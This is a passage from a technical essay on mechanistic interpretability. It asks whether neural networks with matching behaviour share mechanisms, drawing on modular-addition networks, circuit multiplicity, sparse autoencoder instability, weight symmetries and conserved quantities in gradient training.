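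They found similar freedom in ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on MNIST. They altered one network until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while the predicted class of every training image stayed the same, so the original and altered networks lie in the same fiber of the map from weights to predicted classes. Changes that preserve the function exactly, such as duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, also altered the similarities between hidden activations. Rescaled, padded and duplicated networks lost accuracy faster under weight noise than the originals did. The theorems cover every possible solution, including any that training would never reach, so they don't show how much trained networks vary.

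### Clock and pizza

Modular addition is a standard test case for that question. It adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p = 12, so 9 + 5 = 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with p = 59. In many of these networks, the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) place the numbers from 0 to 58 around a circle. A network can use such a circle to add in at least two ways.

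The clock procedure adds angles. With p = 12, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, the same direction as 60, which is the position of 2. The network holds the coordinates of the points and not the angles themselves, so it has to multiply:

cos(A + B) = cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B, and sin(A + B) = sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B.

Nanda and colleagues had already found this procedure in a transformer in 2023. Attention can do the multiplying.

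The pizza procedure takes the midpoint of the two points instead. For 9 and 5, the midpoint is (−0.43, −0.25), halfway from the centre to the edge at 210 degrees. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it is on the edge at 30 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs with sum 2 lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and doubling the midpoint's angle identifies the answer, because 2 × 30 is 60 and 2 × 210 is 420, which is the same direction as 60.

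A network can approximate the doubling with absolute values, each of which takes two ReLU neurons. For a midpoint (x, y), it computes |x| − |y| and (|x + y| − |x − y|)/√2. For the midpoint of 9 and 5, these are 0.18 and 0.35, which give a direction of 63 degrees, and the number nearest that direction is 2.

This procedure fails for opposite numbers. The pairs 4 and 10 and 5 and 11 both have their midpoint at the centre, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. When p is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs have midpoints close to the centre, which makes errors likely. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle can be close together on another.

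### How Zhong and colleagues told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight and so can't multiply. Both solve the task. The clock procedure gives a candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2π/p. The pizza procedure multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the distance from the centre of the circle to the midpoint between the points for a and b. With p = 12, the clock score of the correct answer is always 1, but the pizza score is 1 for 1 + 1, 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 4 + 10.

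They therefore measured how much the correct answer's score depends on a − b. Their "distance irrelevance" is 0 if the difference between the inputs completely determines that score, and close to 1 if the difference barely helps predict it. It was 0.17 with constant attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. They also measured how a small change to each embedding affects the scores. A procedure that uses only the midpoint responds equally to both inputs, while the clock generally doesn't. The responses to the two inputs had a similarity of 99.4% with constant attention and 33.4% with ordinary attention.

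In a third test, they removed all but one circle from the embeddings. The accuracy of the constant-attention network fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong for certain values of a − b. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

This is good evidence that the two networks use different procedures, but they are not in the same fiber of the realization map. They give the same answers with different scores, and anyone who has all the scores can calculate distance irrelevance without examining the inside of either network. So the example shows that a network's answers don't determine its mechanism, which is weaker than showing that the function it computes doesn't determine it.

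Clock and pizza also don't cover every network. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at a higher strength, and some seemed to combine the two. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those to be analyzed later.

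### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks both implement one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and the two cosets share exactly one number. For 9 + 5, both remainders are 2, and the only number from 0 to 11 that fits is 2.

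The integers mod 59 have no such classes because 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues use approximate cosets instead. A neuron's input follows a wave of some frequency f, which places each number a at the angle 2πfa/p on a circle, where p is the modulus. The neuron is active for numbers that are close together on that circle. One such group leaves many candidate answers, but fewer candidates are common to all the groups as more frequencies are added, and the correct answer gets the highest total.

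A few frequencies are enough to separate the correct answer from the others. If the scores are sums of cosines, their theorem implies that with p = 59, four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of putting the correct answer's score more than 0.4 above every other score. When p is a thousand times as large, nine frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a lead above 0.9. The number of frequencies in the trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of p.

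McCracken and colleagues tested the idea on transformers of both kinds and on simpler networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, nearly all neurons closely followed the predicted waves, and replacing them with fitted waves usually left accuracy unchanged. In later layers, the transformers also needed waves in the sum a + b, while the simpler networks did not. They accept that the designs therefore still differ in some ways at the level of neurons, and compare clock and pizza to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

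In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the clock does not occur naturally. They examined one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In both, the first-layer signals for one frequency lay almost entirely in a plane and filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza procedure do.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. They compared the results using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that is 0 if they are identical. The distance was 0.024 between networks with ordinary attention and those with constant attention. Simpler networks that add the embeddings directly were 0.124 from those with ordinary attention and 0.097 from those with constant attention. This measure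 is based only on where neurons respond most strongly, so it ignores their outgoing weights. They also counted the holes in the shape that the activations form, which ignores all sizes and distances.

A shared disc in the first layer does not remove the difference in scores that Zhong's team measured, because later weights can use the same disc in different ways. The verdict on clock and pizza depends on which description we choose:

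| Description | Are clock and pizza networks alike? |
|---|---|
| Answers | yes |
| Scores of the answers | no |
| Shape of the first-layer activations | nearly |
| How the two inputs combine | multiplication or absolute values, though Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute this |
| General strategy | yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |

Each row is a different map from weight settings to descriptions. Two networks can share a fiber of one map but not of another, so whether they work alike depends on the map we choose. A map can be too coarse, such as one that describes every network that solves the task as "adds two numbers and keeps the remainder". The abstract algorithm is a better description because it predicts the waves and the number of frequencies, and a trained network could contradict either prediction.

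### Two networks that draw one skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks whose outputs match much more closely. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so a single image shows the network's output at every position. One is a network from Picbreeder that draws a skull. Visitors to the Picbreeder website bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring, and an evolutionary algorithm altered and gradually enlarged the networks that produced the images.

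Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network of the same design, starting from new random weights, to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce images that look identical.

Each hidden neuron also has one value per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image. In the evolved network, these images are symmetric from early layers on, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, most are irregular patchworks, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's version a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because separate mechanisms produce things that a single mechanism could have produced, such as the two sides of the skull, and entangled because features that should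 be independent affect each other.

Pictures of single neurons could mislead, since a rotation may make an orderly representation look disorderly. But the two networks also respond differently to changes in their weights. Changing one weight in the evolved network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while in the trained network it distorts the whole image. The difference remained when the researchers moved the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how anyone views the neurons. As with weight noise in linear networks, the two networks have matching outputs, but the networks near them in weight space behave very differently.

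This shows that two networks of the same design can produce practically the same outputs in very different ways, and that ordinary training can produce one of them. It doesn't show how often that happens, because the main comparison is between one evolved network and one trained network, with two more images in an appendix. The two networks were also made differently in several ways, since the evolved one grew from a small network, was guided by people's choices and never had a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, aimed at a fixed image, produced larger networks than Picbreeder had. That suggests the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

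Two later studies make the contrast less sharp. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised networks for such images, but only within a narrow range of depth and connectivity. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) used vision-language models instead of people to make the selections. Changing the weights of the resulting skull network had smoother effects than changing those of the gradient-trained one, but no weight neatly controlled the eyes or mouth.

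Extending this argument from a network that draws a skull to a language model is much harder to justify. A network that has to draw only one image gains little from a general representation of symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues say that training on many skulls might unify the network's representations of the two sides. Their evidence from language models consists mostly of inconsistent behaviour. For example, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. Separate counting mechanisms would explain this, but so would a single mechanism that receives less reliable information about animals. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, but correct answers alone can't establish whether separate mechanisms had merged.

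### Do trained networks become more similar?

Other researchers have found similar representations across many networks. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), networks that start from different random weights often develop functionally similar features. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the broader platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if the models differ in design or one works with images and another with text.

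To test this, we need a measure of similarity, and every measure treats some different representations as equal:

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity | how well a linear map predicts one representation from the other | any invertible linear change |
| Representational similarity analysis | the two similarity matrices | rotation and overall scale |
| Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | the similarity matrices after centring | rotation, shift and overall scale |
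| SVCCA | the main directions of variation, matched by linear maps | linear changes among those directions, and all smaller variation |
| Procrustes distance | what differs after the best rotation | rotation, and usually shift and overall scale |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | how many of each input's closest neighbours match | all distances, if the neighbours stay the same |

In the copying example, an invertible matrix turns one representation into the other, so linear predictivity is perfect, but the similarity matrices differ greatly. Braun and colleagues found that linear predictivity between their linear networks depended more on the solution types than on whether the networks computed the same function. Comparing nearest neighbours is more permissive in another way, since points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as points at 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,001.

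Huh's team relied mainly on neighbour overlap, and found that it rose with the models' capability. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tests whether such trends survive a correction for chance. Scores can rise with model size even if nothing converges, especially when a study reports the best score over all pairs of layers, because larger models often have more layers to pair. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 48-layer models have 2,304. The correction estimates chance scores by shuffling the data so that the inputs to the two models no longer correspond.

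According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction largely removed the trend with scale for CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes distance, but not for the neighbour-based measures. Larger models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. The results therefore support only the narrower claim that local neighbourhoods converge.

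Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, object that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA when applied to the maximum over layers. They consider it an open question whether representations also converge globally. They arrange criteria for alignment in a partial order, with the hypothesis's full convergence at the top and neighbour overlap near the bottom. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. These views are easier to reconcile if "convergence" means agreement about neighbours.

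Even firm evidence of convergence would only partly answer whether networks that behave alike work alike. Studies of scale compare models whose outputs may also be getting closer, and similar outputs can by themselves make final representations similar, as in the case of one-to-one linear heads discussed above. A more direct test would compare the earlier layers of networks that behave the same way. The choice of layers also matters for the two skull networks. Their outputs match at every pixel, so the best similarity score over all layers, including the output layer, would be nearly perfect even though their hidden layers look nothing alike.

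## Does access to weights and activations single out one explanation?

Researchers who have a network's files know every weight and can record every activation on any input. Their observation map returns θ itself, so each fiber contains a single weight setting, and by the fiber criterion they can determine every property of the weights. But an explanation is a simplified description of the network, and several descriptions of the same θ may meet the standards for judging them.

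XOR outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network that computes XOR might work out "A or B" and "A and B", then output 1 if the first is true and the second false. Or it might work out "A but not B" and "B but not A", then output 1 if either is true. Both explanations give the right output for all four combinations of inputs. To choose between them, we have to look for the intermediate values inside the network, and the result depends on what we count as finding them.

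### Two ways to search

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the usual standards accept only one explanation, using networks small enough to list every candidate. The main example is a network that computes XOR perfectly. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, with 18 connections in total.

Méloux and colleagues use a strategy they call "where-then-what", in which a researcher first finds a circuit (a part of the network that gives the same answers as the whole) and then interprets it. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate by choosing a cutoff and counting activations above it as 1 and those below it as 0. An interpretation is valid if every neuron's gate outputs that neuron's value when given the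 values of the neurons that feed it.

The "what-then-where" strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for neurons that carry its intermediate values. The test, called an interchange intervention, is to run the network on one input, record the activations of the chosen neurons, and insert them while the network processes another input. The network's output should then match what the algorithm gives when the corresponding intermediate value is swapped in the same way. For example, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" gives 0 for the input (1, 1). If we replace the value of "A and B" with 0, its value for the input (0, 1), the algorithm gives 1, so the network should too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

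The XOR network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. Méloux and colleagues tried the other strategy with only two algorithms, although they had listed 56 formulas for XOR. They found 159 ways to place these two algorithms in the network with 100% accuracy, including at least one for each.

### How different are the explanations?

The paper lists 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network of the same size. Some of this multiplicity arises because a neuron's activations can be divided into true and false at different cutoffs. One neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. With a cutoff between the top two levels, the neuron is a NOR gate, which is true only if both inputs are false. With a cutoff between the bottom two, it is a NAND gate, which is false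 only if both inputs are true. Both readings are valid because the neuron distinguishes three cases and a binary reading has to merge two of them. If three values were allowed, one could describe the neuron as tracking how many inputs are 1.

Other interpretations differ only in situations that never arise in the network's normal operation. For example, the output neuron could be computing "not P" or "Q and not P", where P and Q are the two neurons that feed it. These gates disagree only when P and Q are both 0. None of the four inputs produces that combination, so it occurs only if an experimenter forces it.

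The totals therefore overstate how many substantially different accounts there are. Méloux and colleagues use a strict standard, counting two explanations as incompatible if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. But they also miss some explanations, because their circuit interpretations never spread one gate over several neurons. The choice of vocabulary also doesn't explain why two different algorithms passed the interchange test perfectly.

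### Larger networks and harder tasks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for where-then-what and from 8 to 3,700 for what-then-where. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit figures are lower limits, because the search skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

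Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Adding noise to the training inputs lowered the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the total number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000. Training to a lower loss had little effect.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, so they searched only its last few layers, which have 21 connections, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduced the output. Joining any of these to the complete earlier part gives a valid circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209. A large network can therefore have many circuits, but the ones found differ only in a very small part of it. The search does not show how many circuits an analyst would find in the earlier layers, which hold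 nearly all the weights.

### Circuits in language models

Researchers often support an explanation of a language model by changing a group of neurons and showing that the model's answer changes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, gave an example with a riddle about *The Lion King*. Solving the riddle takes two steps, from the film to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to Scar. Removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba".

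Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. He selected his own groups of 12 neurons, rather than using Goodfire's, in three models with one to two billion weights. For each two-step question, he replaced the group's activations with those from the first step alone (for example, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the group.

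The full group made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, and random groups never did. A smaller subset was usually enough. On the Lion King question, the smallest such subsets had four, seven and eight neurons in the three models. In some cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

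Two separate subsets could come from a single mechanism with more contributors than it needs, since the neurons' effects roughly added up. If each neuron lowers the correct answer's lead by one point and the lead is 2.5 points, any three neurons are enough to eliminate it. If the effects add exactly, two separate subsets can both succeed only when the whole group's effect is more than twice the lead. This would explain why separate subsets were more common when the lead was small (13 of 15 cases) than when it was large (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the results.

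A more direct test is to use a circuit outside the conditions in which it was found. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the model has to continue a sequence such as A B C D … A B C with D. Circuits found using prompts with common tokens had different connections from those found using rare ones. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa, so the differences may not mean that the models copy common and rare tokens in different ways. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

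Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits. They checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests separated those mechanisms. The study covers only connections between whole components, so the models could still treat common and rare tokens differently within a component.

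However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst has to make and obtained circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. Some non-uniqueness also comes from the definition of a circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, unless a circuit has to be minimal, we can add a variable that never affects the output, or change the coordinates of an intermediate result, and get another circuit that matches the model equally well. Requiring minimality would exclude the extra variable but not the change of coordinates, and finding a minimal circuit is computationally intractable in general.

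### Recodings that do the work themselves

Interchange interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. An algorithm's intermediate value may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually recode a layer's activations with an invertible function, called an alignment map, swap some of the recoded numbers, and convert the result back into activations. Most studies allow only linear alignment maps, such as rotations, but the underlying theory, causal abstraction, doesn't require linearity.

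Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The theorem has four further conditions:

- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as with text.
- No layer may merge two inputs.
- Every layer must have activations that lead to each possible output.
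- The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

Under these conditions, a sufficiently complicated alignment map can act as a kind of lookup table. If no layer maps different inputs to the same activations, the activations identify the input, as a language model's hidden states usually identify the prompt. The map can therefore compute the value the algorithm would have at that point. After a swap, it can return activations that make the remaining layers give the answer the algorithm requires. Since the map itself can compute what the algorithm computes, passing the test provides almost no information about how the network solves the task.

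Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent can learn such maps in practice. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the network's third layer, which would suggest that the intermediate comparisons are no longer available there. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even for a network with random weights.

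The language task was to identify who receives an object in a sentence with two names. Non-linear maps aligned a simple algorithm almost perfectly with Pythia models that still had random weights. They also aligned it with two small trained models that had failed to learn the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

A researcher can expose a weakness in the alignments by testing them on sentences with names that did not appear while the map was being trained. Accuracy on these sentences was low, even though results were good on new sentences with familiar names. Learning a map can also be harder than proving that one exists. For an algorithm that merely copies the first object before comparing, accuracy stayed at about 50%, and further experiments suggested that the map was not powerful enough.

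Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids the trivial result, and accuracy with linear maps followed the Pythia model's actual performance more closely during training. But the restriction means assuming that networks store information linearly, and other studies have found information stored non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

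### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

Some methods search for the units in which a network represents information, without starting from a proposed algorithm. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. For example, one feature may respond to percentage signs and another to adverbs of frequency. Some researchers hoped that SAEs would find the features the network itself uses.

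Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed. Since the order of features is arbitrary, they paired each feature in one SAE with a counterpart in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its input weights and output weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its counterpart's.

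Only 42% of the features were shared between runs. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Many unshared features were easy to interpret, so being easy to interpret does not show that another run would find the same feature. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. The model was identical in every run, so all the variation came from the analysis.

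Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 to study the features that fail to reappear across runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features affected the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many unstable features were removed to make up for their being active less often.

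Taken together, however, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known features, 80 pointing in independent directions and 20 lying in a single plane. SAEs found the 80 almost every time. They also found the plane, but they divided it differently in each run, and the features they used there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A plane has no preferred set of directions, so a claim about the plane can hold in every run even if a claim about one direction within it does not. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

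Feature stability also depends on the type of SAE. An older type with a gentler penalty on active features had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately at a similar level of sparsity. About 8% of the standard type's features were still unstable after training on ten billion tokens.

### A check with a known symmetry

Researchers can check whether an explanation depends on an arbitrary feature of the weights by applying a parameter symmetry, such as reordering or rescaling hidden units. This changes the weights but not the function the network computes. They can then repeat the analysis and see whether the explanation changes.

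Let f(x) = v·[wx]₊ be a network with one ReLU neuron, and suppose its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. For positive w, the squared error is (vw − 1)². The weights w = 1 and v = 1 fit the example exactly. Rescaling the neuron by a factor of 10 gives w = 10 and v = 0.1.

| Description | w = 1, v = 1 | w = 10, v = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output for x = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Inputs that activate the neuron | x > 0 | x > 0 |
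| Neuron's activation for x = 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Sum of the squared weights | 2 | 100.01 |
| Sharpness of the loss | 4 | 200.02 |

Sharpness here means the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction. Small changes dw and dv alter the product vw by about v·dw + w·dv, and the loss is the square of this change. The loss rises fastest when (dw, dv) points along (v, w), where its second derivative is 2(v² + w²). The rescaled network is therefore at a minimum 50 times as sharp, although it gives the same output for every input. Dinh and colleagues used such rescalings in 2017 to argue that flatness alone can't explain why some networks generalise well.

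The original statement is still true even though the result changes. The first network is less sensitive to noise in its weights, as with the linear networks described earlier. But "this solution is flat" describes one weight setting, so it can't explain behaviour that every setting in the fiber shares.

We could rescale each ReLU neuron in a real network by a random positive factor, shuffle the neurons within each layer, and confirm that the outputs agree up to rounding. A method that selects the neurons with the largest activations will then probably select different ones. The selection will stay the same if the method instead multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it, because rescaling multiplies the activation and divides the gradient by the same factor. Yavuz used a score of this kind to shortlist neurons.

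SAEs can fail the check when they take neuron activations as input. They minimise squared error, so multiplying one neuron's activations by ten makes errors in that neuron count a hundred times as much. The SAE may then learn different features. Symmetries inside the SAE are easier to handle. Paulo and Belrose allow for reordering when they match features, and standard training removes rescaling by fixing the length of each feature's output weights.

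An explanation that is supposed to follow from the function must pass the check, but passing doesn't prove that it does. We can only apply symmetries we know, and the fiber may contain settings that none of them produces. The check also can't be used to choose between two explanations that both pass, such as the NOR and NAND readings of one neuron. Rescaling that neuron would multiply both cutoffs by the same factor, so both readings would remain valid.

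### Methods that remove redundancy

A method can describe the network in a form that symmetries don't affect, instead of checking for them afterwards. The "interaction basis", which Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2024 in the same work as their effective parameter count, chooses new coordinates for each layer's activations based on how much the activations vary and how strongly later layers respond to them. In the rescaled neuron above, the variance of the activation is multiplied by 100 and the squared sensitivity of the output to it is divided by 100, so their product is unchanged. The method drops directions in which this product is zero, because either the activations don't vary in those directions or later layers don't respond to them.

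In a companion paper, the group tested a practical version, the local interaction basis. In networks trained on modular addition and small images, it gave features that interacted more sparsely than those from principal component analysis, which uses only the variation in activations. It brought no substantial improvement in language models. One limitation is that the method can't give a layer more new coordinates than it has neurons, and many researchers believe language models represent more features than that.

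Parameter decomposition, which dates from 2025, divides up the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight setting as a sum of components, and seeks components that are each simple and of which the network needs only a few for any one input. Without these requirements, the division would be arbitrary. For example, a layer that copies two numbers is the sum of a part that copies the first and a part that copies the second, but also of a part that preserves the direction (1, 1) and a part that preserves (1, −1). If only one of the two numbers is non-zero at a time, the first division needs one part per input and the second needs both, so the first is preferable. If inputs point equally in all directions, this rule gives no reason to prefer either.

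Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and their colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, and used it to recover known mechanisms from several toy models. It took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. A successor from the same year, stochastic parameter decomposition, randomly weakens components that supposedly don't matter for a given input and checks that the output stays the same. It was less sensitive to its settings and worked on somewhat larger, though still small, models. Recovering a known answer from a toy model is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a large language model has only one good decomposition. The symmetry check also applies here, because a measure of simplicity based on the size of the weights can change when we rescale neurons.

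### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One pragmatic reply is that it doesn't matter how many explanations fit, provided the one in use makes correct predictions and supports successful interventions. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and cite a dispute that involved it. Makelov and colleagues had warned that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Wu and colleagues answered, among other things, that the criticised method still predicted and controlled the model's behaviour.

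Whether this is enough depends on the purpose. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes pragmatic interpretability, which focuses on particular safety tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which aims for complete mechanistic understanding. Someone who wants to suppress one behaviour can use either of two circuits if both do the job, but predicting a model's behaviour in a new situation requires knowing whether the competing explanations agree about that situation. Some alignment maps worked on familiar names but failed on new ones, so success in one setting doesn't guarantee success in another.

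Another reply is that combining several criteria will narrow the choice. Yavuz gives an example in which a single criterion misleads. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a small model lowered the correct answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held on new questions. By the usual standards, these neurons help produce the answer. But replacing their activations with those from other capital-city questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on these neurons having their usual values, but they showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city.

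Extra criteria can rule out bad explanations, but it is less clear that they leave only one. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation did not single one out in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one. They consider it more promising to require a justification for every component an explanation omits, or to test each explanation at several levels of description. They also say that uniqueness may be unattainable, as in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

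A third position is that many explanations are acceptable as long as they are equivalent in some stated sense. The copying circuits are an example, since they have different connections but can replace one another. The SAE features that divide the same plane in different ways are another. The earlier theorem about one-to-one linear heads has the same form, since it shows that the function determines the final representation up to an invertible linear map.

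Researchers have to choose the equivalence carefully, because a loose enough one makes every explanation correct. If any invertible recoding counts as harmless, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that all algorithms for a task are equally good explanations of a network that meets the theorem's conditions. Under a stricter equivalence that allows only reordering and rescaling, two SAEs that divide up the same plane differently give conflicting explanations. A researcher who claims uniqueness up to an equivalence therefore has to say which changes count as harmless, preferably before comparing results, and show that those changes don't alter the predictions the explanation is needed for.

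## Does knowing how a network was trained narrow the possibilities?

Training reaches only some members of a fiber. It starts from particular weights and changes them by a fixed rule, so someone who knows the starting weights and the rule can exclude some weight settings that compute the same function.

### A quantity that stays constant

Suppose we train the two-weight network f(x) = abx on one example with input 1 and correct output 1. The weights that fit it form the hyperbola ab = 1. Let r = ab − 1 be the error and ½r² the loss. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss and to a chosen step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps:

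da/dt = −rb and db/dt = −ra.

The quantity a² − b², which we can call the imbalance, then changes at the rate 2a(−rb) − 2b(−ra) = 0, so it keeps its starting value throughout training.

A flow that starts at (2, 0) has imbalance 4 and can reach ab = 1 only near (2.06, 0.49). One that starts at (0.1, 0.1) has imbalance 0 and ends at (1, 1). Both trained networks compute f(x) = x, and knowing only that function would allow any value of a except 0. Conserving the imbalance doesn't guarantee a fit. A flow that starts at (0.1, −0.1) also has imbalance 0, but both weights shrink towards 0 and the network never learns the example.

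The conserved quantity comes from the rescaling symmetry. Increasing a and decreasing b by the same small percentage moves the weights in the direction (a, −b) and leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so gradient flow has no component in that direction. Because a² − b² increases fastest in that same direction, gradient flow can't change it.

*Neural Mechanics* (2020) applies this reasoning to other symmetries. If adding the same number to several weights has no effect, as with the output biases before a softmax, the sum of those weights stays constant. If only the direction of a weight vector matters, because the network normalises the result, the vector's length stays constant.

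### Weight decay, finite steps and noise

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, here (μ/2)(a² + b²), which pulls each weight towards 0. The imbalance then shrinks at the rate 2μ(a² − b²), so for μ = 0.01 it halves about every 35 units of time. Training therefore drifts towards a = b, the point on the hyperbola with the smallest a² + b². The penalty also changes the function slightly, because training settles at slope 0.99 instead of 1. After 10 units of time, a network that starts at (2, 0) still has an imbalance of about 3.3, so we need to know how long training lasted as well as whether it used weight decay.

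Finite steps also break conservation, because with step size η each step multiplies the imbalance by exactly 1 − η²r², where r is the error. The effect is small for small steps and stops once the error reaches 0. Starting from (2, 0), training with step size 0.1 lowers the imbalance only from 4 to 3.94.

Larger steps can rule out part of the fiber. Near an exact fit, each step of size η multiplies the error by about 1 − η(a² + b²). At (2.06, 0.49) with η = 0.5, this factor is −1.24, so the error grows in magnitude and training can't settle there, ending at a flatter point instead.

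| Training rule | End point from (2, 0) |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.06, 0.49) |
| Steps of size 0.1 | (2.04, 0.49) |
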